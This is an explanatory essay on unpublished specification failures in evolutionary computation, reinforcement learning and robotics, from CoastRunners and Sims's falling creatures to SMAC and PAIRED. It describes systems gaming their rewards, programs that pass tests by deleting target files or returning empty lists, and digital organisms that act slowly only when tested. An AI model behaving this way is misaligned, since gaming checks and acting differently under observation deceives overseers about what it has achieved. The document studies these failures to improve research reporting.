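# Specification failures that AI researchers fixed and did not publish

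## What is a specification failure, and when does one go unrecorded?

A specification failure happens when the written objective, or the training or test environment, lets a system score well without doing what its designers intended. Researchers have seen these failures in evolutionary computation, robotics, game playing and language models. Often a researcher notices the problem, changes the objective or the simulator, reruns the experiment and publishes the version that worked. The original failure may then go unrecorded, and only the people who saw it would know about it.

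### Scores and stand-ins

Many AI systems improve by trying things and receiving a score. In reinforcement learning, a program, usually called the agent, acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated room. A reward function scores the agent's behavior, and training adjusts the agent to raise that score. Evolutionary algorithms use a fitness function to score each candidate in a population. The high scorers reproduce with small random changes, and the cycle repeats. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of breeding control programs for a legged robot. Each program is scored by how far the robot walks before falling, and the programs that get furthest are used to breed the next generation.

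Distance before falling is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal of walking well. Designers use proxies because the real goal is usually expensive or awkward to measure. Problems start when training optimizes strongly for the proxy. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical office-cleaning robot that does its best work when it uses a lot of bleach, so its designers reward it for using bleach. The robot can then earn reward by pouring bleach down the drain. Bleach use was correlated with good cleaning under ordinary circumstances, but the correlation broke once bleach use was rewarded. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law.

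Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. Reward hacking is specification gaming by a system that learns from a reward or is judged by a score. Many authors treat the terms as synonyms, but *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" only for what a model learns in training and separately examines specification gaming in deployment. An exploit is the particular trick a system uses. A patch is a change to the objective, the environment or the permitted actions that removes the exploit.

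### A robot that earns more by making a mess

Suppose a team builds a cleaning robot and gives it one point for every unit of dirt it collects. In a room with 100 units of dirt, cleaning properly earns 100 points. But the robot can also open its own bin, tip the dirt back onto the floor, and collect it again. If it collects 20 units a minute this way, it earns 1,200 points in an hour, twelve times the score for cleaning properly, and the room never stays clean.

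The numbers are invented, but the idea is old. In the standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) warned that an agent rewarded for the amount of dirt it cleans up will bring dirt in to clean. They also explained that people choose such a measure because weighing the dirt is easier than judging how clean the floor is.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, put the problem in formal terms. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J is the total reward a policy can expect. A proxy and a true reward are "hackable" if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

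J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

The proxy gives honest cleaning (π) a score of 100 and the dumping loop (π′) a score of 1,200. A reward based on the state of the floor would rank π higher, so the two reward functions are a hackable pair.

Leaving something out of the reward does not always cause this. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, the owner of a house values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no choice of rooms scores higher on the proxy while being strictly worse for the owner. But if the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. Safe proxies are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may use any policy, including ones that act partly at random, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only when one of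 them is constant, meaning that it gives the same reward whatever the agent does. Their definition is conservative, as they say, because it counts a proxy as hackable if a bad pair of policies exists, even if training never reaches one. Still, the result makes it unsurprising that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length introduction to the field, treats reward hacking as "a practical daily issue".

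The team watches a recording of the robot, sees it dumping dirt, and considers two fixes. One is to change the reward so that the robot earns a point for each unit by which the floor is cleaner at the end of the hour than at the start. Cleaning without dumping still earns 100, and the dumping loop can no longer earn more. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter in a later edition of the Russell and Norvig textbook, has a similar remedy, which gives a point for each clean square at each time step. The other fix is to leave the reward alone and lock the bin. The robot then can't put dirt back on the floor, so it can again earn at most 100.

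If the team writes its paper after the first patch, the methods section might read, "The reward is the reduction in floor dirt over one hour." After the second patch, it might read, "The robot can move and vacuum, and its bin stays closed." Both sentences are accurate, and another laboratory could rebuild the experiment from either, but neither gives a reader reason to suspect that an earlier robot scored 1,200 by making a mess. One more sentence would disclose the failure: "An earlier reward for each unit of dirt collected led the robot to dump dirt and collect it again."

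Such a sentence would also help the next team, because a patch tends to move the problem elsewhere. Once the robot's score depends on how clean the floor looks, hiding dirt raises the score as much as removing it. Osei (2026) deliberately built almost exactly this situation in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. The world is a grid of 25 cells with four patches of dirt and a disposal bin, and the agent can cover dirt with a rug. The proxy reward counts the cells that a cheap sensor does not read as dirty, while the true reward counts dirt delivered to the bin. After 500 rounds of training on the proxy, the agent covered two patches and delivered none. It finished with a proxy reward of 23 out of a possible 24 and a true reward of 0.

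Osei then penalised the agent for covering dirt and for ending a round still holding dirt, and added recordings of genuine cleaning to the training data. The patched agent also scored 23 on the proxy, but it covered nothing and delivered two of the four units. The patch did not completely fix the failure, since Osei's accounting still shows one penalised unit. Because the agent covered nothing, that unit must be dirt it picked up and never delivered.

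### What counts, and what only looks similar

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides specification failures into those caused by a flawed reward and those caused by a flawed environment. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes examples of both. A robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over. In another case the reward was reasonable, but the simulator's physics allowed a walking robot to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. A flawed reward usually needs to be replaced, and a flawed environment needs a repair to the simulator or a rule that the designers had left implicit. Dharna and colleagues concede that the boundary is fuzzy, because reward and environment define the task together. For example, either a new reward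 or a locked bin would fix the dumping robot's behavior.

Ordinary bugs differ from specification failures, and OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes one of each. The team was training a language model on the judgments of outside labellers. In one run, a code change flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would normally produce gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of a second term in the objective, which kept the text fluent. The model learned to write the sexually explicit material that labellers had instructions to rate lowest. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. This was an ordinary bug because the code departed from the objective the team had chosen, and the remedy was to make the code match it.

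The other failure in that project came from the original labelling instructions rather than a coding error, so restoring those instructions could not fix it. The labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy in summaries but none about copying. They preferred copied sentences, which are quick to check, and the model learned to copy. Only 2.5 percent of the sentences in its summaries of news articles were new, compared with 96.7 percent in the human-written reference summaries.

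Bugs in a simulator are hard to place in either category. They are coding errors, but they belong with specification failures when the agent earns its score through them and the score still looks like success. A sliding robot that covers a lot of ground looks fine on a graph, whereas the sign-flipped language model would have looked terrible to anyone who read the labellers' ratings. Some bugs in the reward give the agent nothing to exploit. OpenAI (2018) reported that OpenAI Five, its system for the team video game Dota 2, was heavily penalised for reaching level 25, and that this bug went unfixed while the system was already beating amateur teams.

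Some solutions surprise everybody and are perfectly good. A robot that cleans the whole room in reverse has done the job. The famous real case is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Experts did not expect the move, and it was pivotal in the game. Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 and the flipped Lego block at opposite ends of a spectrum and admit that they have no objective way to tell such solutions apart. The difference lies in what the designers intended, which they seldom write down in full. Anyone trying to count failures from published papers therefore depends on the designers both to report the behaviour and to say that they did not want it.

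Researchers may not see the behavior as a failure. Krakovna and colleagues point out that for someone developing learning algorithms, an agent that finds a loophole is a good sign, because the algorithm did raise the score. A paper about a new algorithm could honestly present the 1,200-point robot as a success.

### The boat race

The best-known specification failure in reinforcement learning comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described it in a 2016 OpenAI blog post, *Faulty reward functions in the wild*. Human players understand that the goal is to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around it. The OpenAI team assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race, and put the game into an internal benchmark for racing.

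The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20 percent more than human players on average, and more than anyone could get by completing the course normally, so a table of benchmark scores would have made it look like a superhuman racer.

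Clark and Amodei disclosed this case unusually quickly and fully. They published their post when the team had only recently started using the software involved. In it they stated the assumption they had made, described the exploit and gave the score. They suggested research directions, such as learning from human demonstrations, but did not offer a finished patch. Amodei had been the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* six months earlier, so the team had a use for a vivid example, which may be why they wrote a separate post about the boat. The AI Incident Database now lists the case.

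Even so, when Dharna and colleagues retold the story ten years later, they mistakenly called CoastRunners an Atari game. The original post places it in Universe, OpenAI's software for training agents. The mistake is small, and readers can catch it because the original post is still available.

### From unnoticed to published

Most failures do not get a blog post. The dumping robot could have ended up at any of six stages.

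| Stage | What happens to the dumping robot | What an outsider can find |
|---|---|---|
| Never noticed | The team reports 1,200 points as a good result | A high score and no warning |
| Patched in silence | The team locks the bin and reports 100 points | A description of the patched robot |
| Told orally | A team member tells the story at a conference | Nothing, without having been there |
| Told years later | A team member recounts it in an interview or for a collection | A recollection |
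| A sentence in a methods section | The authors mention that an earlier reward led to dumping | That it happened, with little detail |
| Published as a finding | The dumping is the subject of a paper or post | The set-up, the exploit and the scores |

An unrecorded failure is one that somebody noticed and patched but that appears in no lasting public source. This includes failures that were patched silently and those that people have only described aloud. Failures that nobody noticed are also missing from the literature, but finding them would require more searching rather than a change in publishing habits. Amodei and colleagues warned in 2016 that reward hacking can often go undetected inside a larger system. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit that prompted three models to cheat and found exploits in 22 percent of 1,860 benchmark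 tasks.

Unpublished fixes are hard to illustrate because there is usually no public record to cite. The best evidence that they are common is testimony from researchers. Lehman and colleagues wrote of their own field that "Bugs are fixed, experiments are refocused", and that most of the stories had spread only by word of mouth, in research groups and as comic relief in talks. Some stories are published later. Of the 26 anecdotes that Dharna and colleagues published in 2026, 16 had not been in print before and came from the scientists involved.

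Two sentences written at the time can record a specification failure, its cause and its fix. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about training agents on human judgments, describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead hovered between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The next sentence gives the fix, which was to add visual cues that helped the human judges estimate depth.

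Other short mentions are harder to classify. The OpenAI Five team wrote that they subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each agent's own to stop the agents "finding positive-sum situations", in which both sides could collect reward at once. The agents may have already learned to do this, or an experienced engineer may have anticipated the problem and prevented it. The team's description is consistent with both, so readers can't tell from it whether a failure ever occurred.

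## What did evolutionary computation researchers fix and leave unpublished?

Evolutionary computation is a useful place to start because readers can compare the original papers on some experiments with the researchers' own later accounts. Most of those accounts come from a collection by Lehman and colleagues, which appeared as a preprint in 2018 and in a journal in 2020. Most of the people who ran the experiments below co-wrote it.

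An evolutionary algorithm breeds each new generation from the candidates with the highest fitness scores. In experiments Karl Sims published in 1994, a typical population had 300 members, a fifth of them survived each generation, and the survivors with the highest scores had the most offspring. Each offspring was a mutated copy of one survivor or a blend of two, and runs lasted 50 to 100 generations. This procedure doesn't check how a candidate earned its score. If a body that falls over scores as well as one that walks, it will have just as many offspring, and it will probably appear first because it is much simpler.

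### Sims's falling towers

Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, together with the control systems that moved their joints. For locomotion on land, a creature's fitness was its average ground speed during a simulated life of ten seconds. Sims hoped to see limbs or snakelike movement. According to Lehman and colleagues, the creatures instead became tall and rigid and toppled over, and some added a somersault to keep moving. Tall bodies scored well because when a pole topples, its center of mass moves sideways by about half the pole's length. Doubling a creature's height therefore roughly doubles the distance it covers without using its joints.

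Sims published the fix for virtual creatures that gained speed by falling over, which was to let every creature collapse before scoring began. The web page for the project's video, *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), lists two technical papers from the same year, and both discuss falling. In the paper on walking and swimming, Sims wrote that it can be necessary to stop creatures from reaching high speeds "by simply falling over". The simulation therefore runs without friction or muscle forces until the center of mass has sunk to a stable minimum. In the other paper, pairs of creatures compete for a cube. Each creature starts behind a slanting plane that forces taller ones further back, which helped prevent "the inelegant strategy of simply falling over onto the cube".

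Both passages are at the stage where a failure gets a sentence in a methods section. They describe the exploit and the patch but omit the somersaults, which Lehman and colleagues reported 24 years later.

The errors in Sims's simulator are less well documented. Lehman and colleagues explain that the simulator first used the Euler method, which calculates motion in small time steps and treats the rate of change as constant within each step. This works well for ordinary motion, but errors accumulate when motion is fast. Some swimming creatures twitched small body parts very quickly, gained energy from the errors and swam at unrealistic speeds. Creatures bred for jumping triggered a fault in the collision code by knocking together the corners of two of their own parts, which threw them into the air.

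Neither story is in the 1994 paper on walking and swimming. The paper describes a different method of calculating motion, called Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg, which estimates its own error and adjusts the size of its steps. This was presumably the fix for the twitching swimmers, but the paper presents it as a routine technical choice. Sims warned that evolving creatures would "inevitably" exploit any bug that leaks energy, and even round-off errors, and called this "a lazy and often amusing approach" to debugging. He seems to be writing from experience, but a reader could not learn about the twitching or the self-inflicted knocks from this warning. Sims's web page also links to a blooper video of creatures with "unexpected methods of cheating".

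Other details in the paper could be either patches or foresight, as with the subtracted reward in OpenAI Five. For swimming, Sims gave extra weight to speed late in the test, so that continuous movement would score higher than a single push at the start. Sims also measured distance from the starting point, so that swimming straight would score higher than circling.

Lehman and colleagues overstated the gap when they wrote in 2020 that the phenomenon was common knowledge among experienced researchers but "nowhere to be found in the academic literature". Sims's papers are counterexamples, and Lehman and colleagues acknowledge in their introduction that some such results had been published. Sims left out mostly details, but those details matter to anyone building a similar simulator.

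Nick Cheney and colleagues, who published work on evolving soft robots in 2013, ran into a related problem. Their simulator saved computing time by taking longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Creatures evolved with only a few cells, and the long steps let their lowest cells sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back out, and the repeated pushes made the creatures vibrate across the floor. The team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed the calculation of the time step. Sims had published his warning about energy leaks 19 years earlier, but it was too general to show which line of code to check.

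### Two ways to measure a jump

Peter Krcah used a different simulator to breed creatures that would jump as high as possible. The first fitness function was the maximum height of a creature's center of gravity during the test. This usually produced creatures about 15 centimeters tall that jumped about 7 centimeters off the ground. Occasionally it produced a tower that stood still but was tall enough that its center of gravity was already high.

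Krcah then changed the measure to the greatest height reached by the block that had started lowest. A motionless tower gains nothing from this because its bottom block never rises. But the next experiments produced some extremely tall creatures whose jumps scored nearly ten times better. Krcah watched them and saw that they were falling over rather than jumping. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, fell headfirst and swung the foot into the air. The foot was the block that had started lowest, so its height counted as a jump.

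Sims had scored jumping by a similar-sounding measure, the maximum height of "the lowest part of the creature", which may have been safer. Krcah's rule picked one block at the start and followed it. If Sims meant whichever part is lowest at each moment, the falling head becomes the lowest part as the foot swings up, and the score stays low. A reader could easily miss this difference in a methods section, and would have little reason to look for it without knowing about the pole.

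Lehman and colleagues end the story there and don't describe a third measure, so in this case their account includes the exploit but not the final patch. They cite a 2008 paper by Krcah for the experiments, which puts the case at "told years later" or higher. The abstract of Krcah's thesis, *Evolutionary development of robotic organisms* (2013), reports that a new algorithm significantly improved performance on every task tested, and does not mention exploits. Abstracts rarely have room for them, so the omission is weak evidence, though it does show how little a headline result reveals about earlier objectives.

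### Programs that passed their tests

GenProg is an evolutionary system for repairing software. Given a faulty program and a set of tests, it evolves variants of the program and scores each one by the number of tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Lab tried it on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. This program passed the tests because an empty list has no numbers out of order. Lehman and colleagues point out that people write tests with human programmers in mind, and few human programmers would submit a sorting program that always returns an empty list.

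In another experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly received perfect scores. The researchers inspected the programs and found that they were still broken. One variant had deleted the target files when it ran. With nothing left to compare against, the fitness function gave perfect scores to that variant and all the other programs, so the scores couldn't show which one was responsible. Falling over had to spread through Sims's population by inheritance, but here one program's exploit raised the scores of the others without being inherited.

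A third project limited each program's processor time to stop runaway computation. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since a sleeping program uses no processor time.

Lehman and colleagues report that changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviors "eventually" worked in all of these cases. They don't describe the individual patches or say how many attempts each took. They cite a 2013 conference paper by Westley Weimer for the empty lists and sleeping programs, and a 2010 paper by Eric Schulte, Stephanie Forrest and Weimer for the deleted files. Judging by those citations, the GenProg failures had been mentioned in print, at least briefly, years before the collection appeared.

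### Organisms that looked slow when tested

Charles Ofria's digital organisms were small programs that copied themselves inside a computer. They had no explicit fitness function, but those that copied faster left more descendants. An organism could speed up its copying by performing certain tasks. Ofria wanted to study how organisms become robust to harmful mutations when mutations are frequent. To isolate that effect, Ofria tried to stop copying rates from improving. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and eliminated the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

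Copying rates stayed flat at first and then began to rise again. Ofria eventually realized that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they seemed not to replicate in the test but copied quickly in the main environment.

Ofria first patched the test by giving it the same random distribution of inputs as the main environment. That helped, but copying rates still rose, because organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. In Lehman and colleagues' example, an organism that performs a task half the time has a 50 percent chance of getting through the test, and the survivors go on to copy faster.

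Ofria eventually fixed the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have outpaced its ancestors. Organisms could then no longer survive by appearing slow in an isolated test.

Lehman and colleagues cite a 2001 paper on evolution at high mutation rates for the research behind this story. They tell the story itself as Ofria's own experience, without a separate citation, so it counts as "told years later" on the scale. A methods section that stated only the final rule would omit two failures.

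### Carbon atoms and climbing robots

William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find a new low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms, similar to a buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the energy between atoms, which served as the fitness function. The algorithm found arrangements with very low energy by putting all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physics model allowed this.

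The physicists changed the model to rule out superimposed atoms, and the team ran the algorithm again. It again found solutions with excellent scores, this time by violating a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration. In the preprint, Lehman and colleagues suggested that the physicists may have wanted a problem solver and not an "edge case detector". The journal version omits this guess.

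The journal version also moved the case from simulator bugs, where the preprint had listed it, to misspecified fitness functions. Either choice is defensible because the energy model was both the simulated world and the source of the score. But anyone who counted failures by type would get different totals from the two versions.

Lehman and colleagues cite no earlier publication for the carbon story, so it counts as "told years later". It also shows another way that failures can go unpublished. In the earlier examples, researchers presumably got a working version eventually and published that. The carbon project stopped after the second exploit, so the researchers may never have written a methods section in which to mention the superimposed atoms.

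In NERO, a video game released in 2005, robot soldiers evolved while people played. The game encouraged players to put up walls so that their robots would learn to go around them. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that carried them straight up the walls and over the top. The development team closed the loophole, and the robots began walking around walls as intended. Players of the finished game had no way of knowing about the wiggle.

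Kenneth Stanley, one of the game's developers, co-authored the collection, and this case also belongs under "told years later". The two versions again differ slightly. According to the preprint, the cause was "apparently" a little-known bug in the game's engine. The journal version omits "apparently". The team may have confirmed the cause in the meantime, or the word may simply have been lost in editing. Either way, the wording changed within two years and under the same group of authors, which is a reason for caution about details that people supplied a decade or more after the event.

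### When the failure became the paper

Some researchers reported the unwanted result as a finding. Marc Schoenauer and colleagues were trying to infer the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. Their fitness function was a standard criterion in geology, based on how the waves line up. The algorithm produced layouts with very high scores, which delighted the team until an expert looked at the layouts and saw chaotic piles of many-sided rocks. The team reported this verdict in their 1999 paper, where they wrote that nobody with "even the smallest experience in seismic data" could regard these layouts as a solution.

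This case is very similar to Punch's. Specialists trusted a standard formula, and the algorithm found high-scoring solutions that no specialist would accept, because the formula left out something every specialist knew. But Schoenauer and colleagues presented evolutionary algorithms in their title as "fitness function debuggers", so a bad layout with a high score supported the paper's point and they had no reason to hide it. Robert Feldt similarly turned an exploit in a simulation of aircraft braking into a line of research on software testing.

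Adrian Thompson's 1996 work on evolved circuits is a less clear case. Thompson used evolution to configure a chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations the circuit did this perfectly, but it depended on the temperature of the laboratory and on manufacturing quirks of that chip. When Thompson disabled parts that were not connected to the main circuit, performance got worse, which suggested that those parts had been contributing through some subtle electromagnetic effect.

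Lehman and colleagues list Thompson's circuit among the solutions that exceeded expectations. An engineer who wanted to use the circuit in another building might well call it a specification failure, since the score didn't reward working at other temperatures or on other chips. Thompson found the circuit's strange physics interesting in its own right.

### One patch after another

Krcah's creatures, Ofria's organisms and Punch's carbon atoms all produced a new exploit after the first patch, because the researchers had blocked one way of getting a high score and left others open. Krcah's new measure stopped towers from scoring by standing still, but a tall body could still score by falling. The physicists ruled out one impossible arrangement of atoms, but their model still allowed at least one more. The patches did not weaken the search, so it found another exploit each time.

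This doesn't always happen. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune were studying whether neural networks could learn new things without forgetting old ones. They evolved networks that were supposed to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensor input. The experiment always alternated food and poison, so a network could score well by eating every second object. The researchers solved the problem by randomizing the order. The NERO team also seems to have needed only one repair to the walls.

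One possible explanation is that Ellefsen's networks and the NERO robots each relied on a single accident, the fixed order and the engine bug respectively, so removing the accident removed the exploit. Krcah's problem was in the measure itself, because many things besides jumping can raise a block off the ground. This is a guess from a handful of stories that Lehman and colleagues chose partly because they were surprising, but it fits Ofria's experience. Two versions of his isolated test failed, and a different kind of measurement succeeded.

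Repeated patching also makes the published record harder to use. The final method may contain several patches, and a later team can't tell which details are essential unless somebody has explained them. Suppose a team wants to rebuild Sims's experiment with less computing time. They might consider skipping the period in which creatures settle before the test, but Sims explains that tall bodies would then score by falling over. They might also consider replacing Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg with the Euler method, which needs less computation. On that choice, the paper offers only a general remark about bugs and round-off errors, so they could easily make the change and lose a week to runs in which creatures move through the water by twitching.

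## What did reinforcement learning and robotics papers leave out?

An evolutionary algorithm breeds many candidates, while reinforcement learning usually improves a single policy by trial and error, starting from more or less random behavior. Reinforcement learning works only if that random behavior sometimes earns a reward. An agent that presses buttons at random will almost never win a battle, so designers often use a shaped reward, which gives points for progress along the way. A shaped reward is a proxy, so an agent can score well on it without achieving the intended goal. Dharna and colleagues cite a 2021 contest for agents that play NetHack, a text-based dungeon game. To win, a player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and bring it back to the surface. Many high-scoring agents instead stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly, because the game score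 rewarded each kill.

Machine-learning papers often have long appendices, where researchers can describe failures that don't fit in the main text. For the StarCraft, PAIRED and Rainbow Teaming projects below, readers can compare the paper and its appendices with what the researchers said later.

### StarCraft agents that let their enemies recover

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a benchmark for teams of cooperating agents. It consists of 14 battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit on one side and sees only what is near that unit. The game's built-in AI controls the enemy. A battle ends when one army is dead or time runs out, and a timeout counts as a defeat for the agents.

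By default, the agents share a shaped reward equal to the damage they deal, plus 10 points for each enemy they kill and 200 for winning. The software scales these numbers so a team can earn about 20 in total.

Units of the Protoss, one of the game's races, have a shield on top of their health, and the shield grows back if nobody damages the unit for a while. The agents also earned reward for removing shield points. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to exploit this by repeatedly letting a Protoss unit's shield recover and then damaging it again, when they could have killed the unit.

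An example with invented numbers shows how agents could gain reward by letting enemy shields grow back and stripping them again. Suppose the enemy army has two units, each with 100 points of health and a shield of 50. Destroying both earns 300 points for damage, 20 for the kills and 200 for the win, or 520 before scaling. Each regrown shield that the agents strip adds another 50, so five add 250, which is more than the 220 for the kills and the win combined. Training discounts later rewards, which makes waiting less attractive. Without that discount, the best plan would be to keep stripping shields for most of the battle and kill the enemy just before time ran out.

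Samvelyan and colleagues mention in the main text of "The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge" (2019) that shields regenerate, and they give the reward for damage in an appendix. Together, these rules let agents earn more reward by waiting for enemy shields to grow back and damaging them again. The paper doesn't mention this exploit or a fix. Dharna and colleagues write that the team patched it, but they don't explain how.

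Later papers suggest that the benchmark kept at least part of the problem. *SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lightweight version of SMAC, explains that a team's total reward should lie between 0 and 20 but can exceed 20 because health and shields regenerate. This publicly hints at the exploit four years after the original paper, but it is only a remark about arithmetic and doesn't describe agents misbehaving. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses the standard dense reward and describes regenerating shields. Perhaps the patch made farming not worthwhile without removing all of the extra reward.

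The exploit probably didn't inflate the published results. SMAC compares algorithms by the share of battles they win, and a team that kept attacking regenerating shields for reward until time ran out would lose. The exploit could be hard to spot on video, though. Six of the 14 battles have Protoss enemies, and in one of these the agents can only win by leading five enemies around the map, staying out of reach, and killing them one at a time. Agents that back away from a damaged enemy might be using this tactic, as the designers wanted, or waiting for its shield to regenerate.

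### Letting the game do the fighting

Jakob Foerster, another author of the benchmark, described a different exploit to Dharna and colleagues. In the first experiments without reward shaping, the rewards went up and the team thought training was on track. Then the team watched the agents and saw that they had learned to run out of the simulator's "field of control", where the game's own AI took over their units and was quite good at fighting.

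Win rate, the benchmark's main measure, would not have exposed this. A battle that the game's AI wins on the agents' behalf still counts as a win, so the learning algorithm would have looked successful.

According to Dharna and colleagues, the team changed the environment's boundary logic so that the built-in AI could no longer intervene. In the 2019 paper, Samvelyan and colleagues describe a similar change in an appendix on the game's settings. An idle StarCraft unit normally fights back when attacked, even without orders. They replaced the agents' units with modified copies that don't do this, to "limit the influence of the StarCraft AI on our agents". They say they wanted agents to explore interesting tactics for themselves.

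This could be all or part of the patch, or it could be a separate precaution, since the appendix is about automatic responses to attack and doesn't mention boundaries. Either way, someone reading it in 2019 could not have learned from it that agents had already let the game fight for them.

The later accounts don't quite agree on the order of events. Dharna and colleagues write that the agents broke the simulator after the team had patched the shield exploit, whereas Foerster says they broke it in the first experiments without reward shaping. SMAC's unshaped reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so agents would have earned nothing by farming shields in those experiments. The two exploits came from different set-ups, and either could have come first.

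Both stories seem to have appeared in full for the first time in August 2026, seven and a half years after the paper.

### An environment designer that played favorites

Agents that train in one kind of environment often fail in others, so Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) wanted to generate varied training environments automatically. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, they discuss an existing approach that trains an adversary to build mazes and rewards it when the agent does badly. The adversary can wall off the goal, and then the agent learns nothing. They describe this failure at length, with graphs, because their own method was meant to solve it.

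Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent. The protagonist is the agent that the researchers want to train, and the antagonist is on the adversary's side. The adversary earns the difference between their scores, called regret:

regret = U(antagonist) − U(protagonist)

Here U is the total reward an agent earns, and both agents face the same environment. In the maze task, an agent that reaches the goal at step M, out of a maximum of T steps, earns 1 − 0.9 × M/T. If the antagonist reaches the goal at step 50 of 250 and the protagonist never does, they earn 0.82 and 0, so the adversary earns 0.82. If the adversary walls off the goal, all three earn 0. The adversary therefore does best by building mazes that can be solved but that the protagonist can't solve yet.

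In the mazes, the adversary finishes building before either agent starts, so it can't treat them differently. Equal treatment is harder to guarantee for a robot. Dennis and colleagues also tested PAIRED on a simulated hopping robot, where the adversary applied extra twisting forces to the robot's joints at every time step as it moved.

According to Dharna and colleagues, attempts to train agents in this kind of robotics task did not work. The adversary appeared to distinguish between the agents, applying noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and making the task easier for the antagonist. Suppose two equally good agents would each score 1,000 if left alone. The adversary can get a regret of 800 by pushing only the protagonist until its score drops to 200, but that regret no longer measures what the protagonist still has to learn.

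The researchers never fully established how the adversary told the agents apart. The agents may have moved differently, so the adversary could tell from the robot's current position which of them was in control. The antagonist might even have learned to return to positions that the adversary could recognize.

The 2020 paper leaves this story out. Dennis and colleagues report the hopper experiment as a success: agents trained with PAIRED coped better with changes in mass and friction than agents trained against a purely hostile adversary. But two details in an appendix look like a patch. The adversary's only input was the current time step, so it could not identify which agent it was facing, and both agents received the same forces.

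This is an inference. The shared forces are weak evidence for it because the definition of regret requires both agents to face the same environment, so a careful team might have used the same forces from the start. The clock is somewhat stronger evidence, because the adversary in the maze experiments had a full view of the environment, but using the clock may just have been the simplest design.

The appendices do include other failures. In one alternative design, the adversary filled in the maze grid square by square. Agents trained this way solved mazes with an average path of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the design in the main experiments. Dennis and colleagues explain why they think this happened and offer advice to anyone designing a similar adversary. They also report two other ways of calculating regret, both of which did worse. The favoritism is missing from the paper,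 which is otherwise quite open about negative results.

The failure is also easy to mistake for the method working properly, because the adversary and the antagonist are supposed to cooperate. The proof that PAIRED trains the protagonist well assumes that they coordinate their choices, and the two less successful ways of calculating regret both disrupted this coordination. The designers wanted the two to find environments that were hard for the protagonist and possible for the antagonist, but giving each agent a different environment raised the same score.

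Dharna and colleagues published the account in August 2026, five years and eight months after the paper.

### Coils that strained a fusion reactor

A tokamak is a fusion reactor that uses magnetic coils to confine a hot plasma. In a project published in 2022, machine-learning researchers worked with physicists at the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne to train a neural network to control the coils. The physicists had spent years refining conventional controllers and doubted that a network could match them. Martin Riedmiller, one of the lead researchers, remembers that the physicists were in awe when the first successful controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds.

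The controller had used coils meant for a different purpose. Riedmiller explained that this put a lot of mechanical strain on the system, and that a human engineer would have known not to do it. The physicists agreed that the controller had found a new strategy, but they asked the team not to use it again because they were afraid that something would eventually break. Dharna and colleagues report that the team removed those coils from the controller's permitted actions and retrained it, and that the new controller also worked.

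Removing the coils was the same kind of fix as locking the cleaning robot's bin. The team could have kept the coils available and subtracted reward for strain, but someone would have had to decide how much strain to accept for a given gain in stability, and a mistake could have damaged the reactor. Removing them was safer, though it ruled out gentle uses that might have helped.

Riedmiller told the story on the TalkRL podcast in August 2023, the year after the paper came out. That was much sooner than the disclosures about StarCraft or PAIRED, but an engineer designing another controller could easily miss a podcast.

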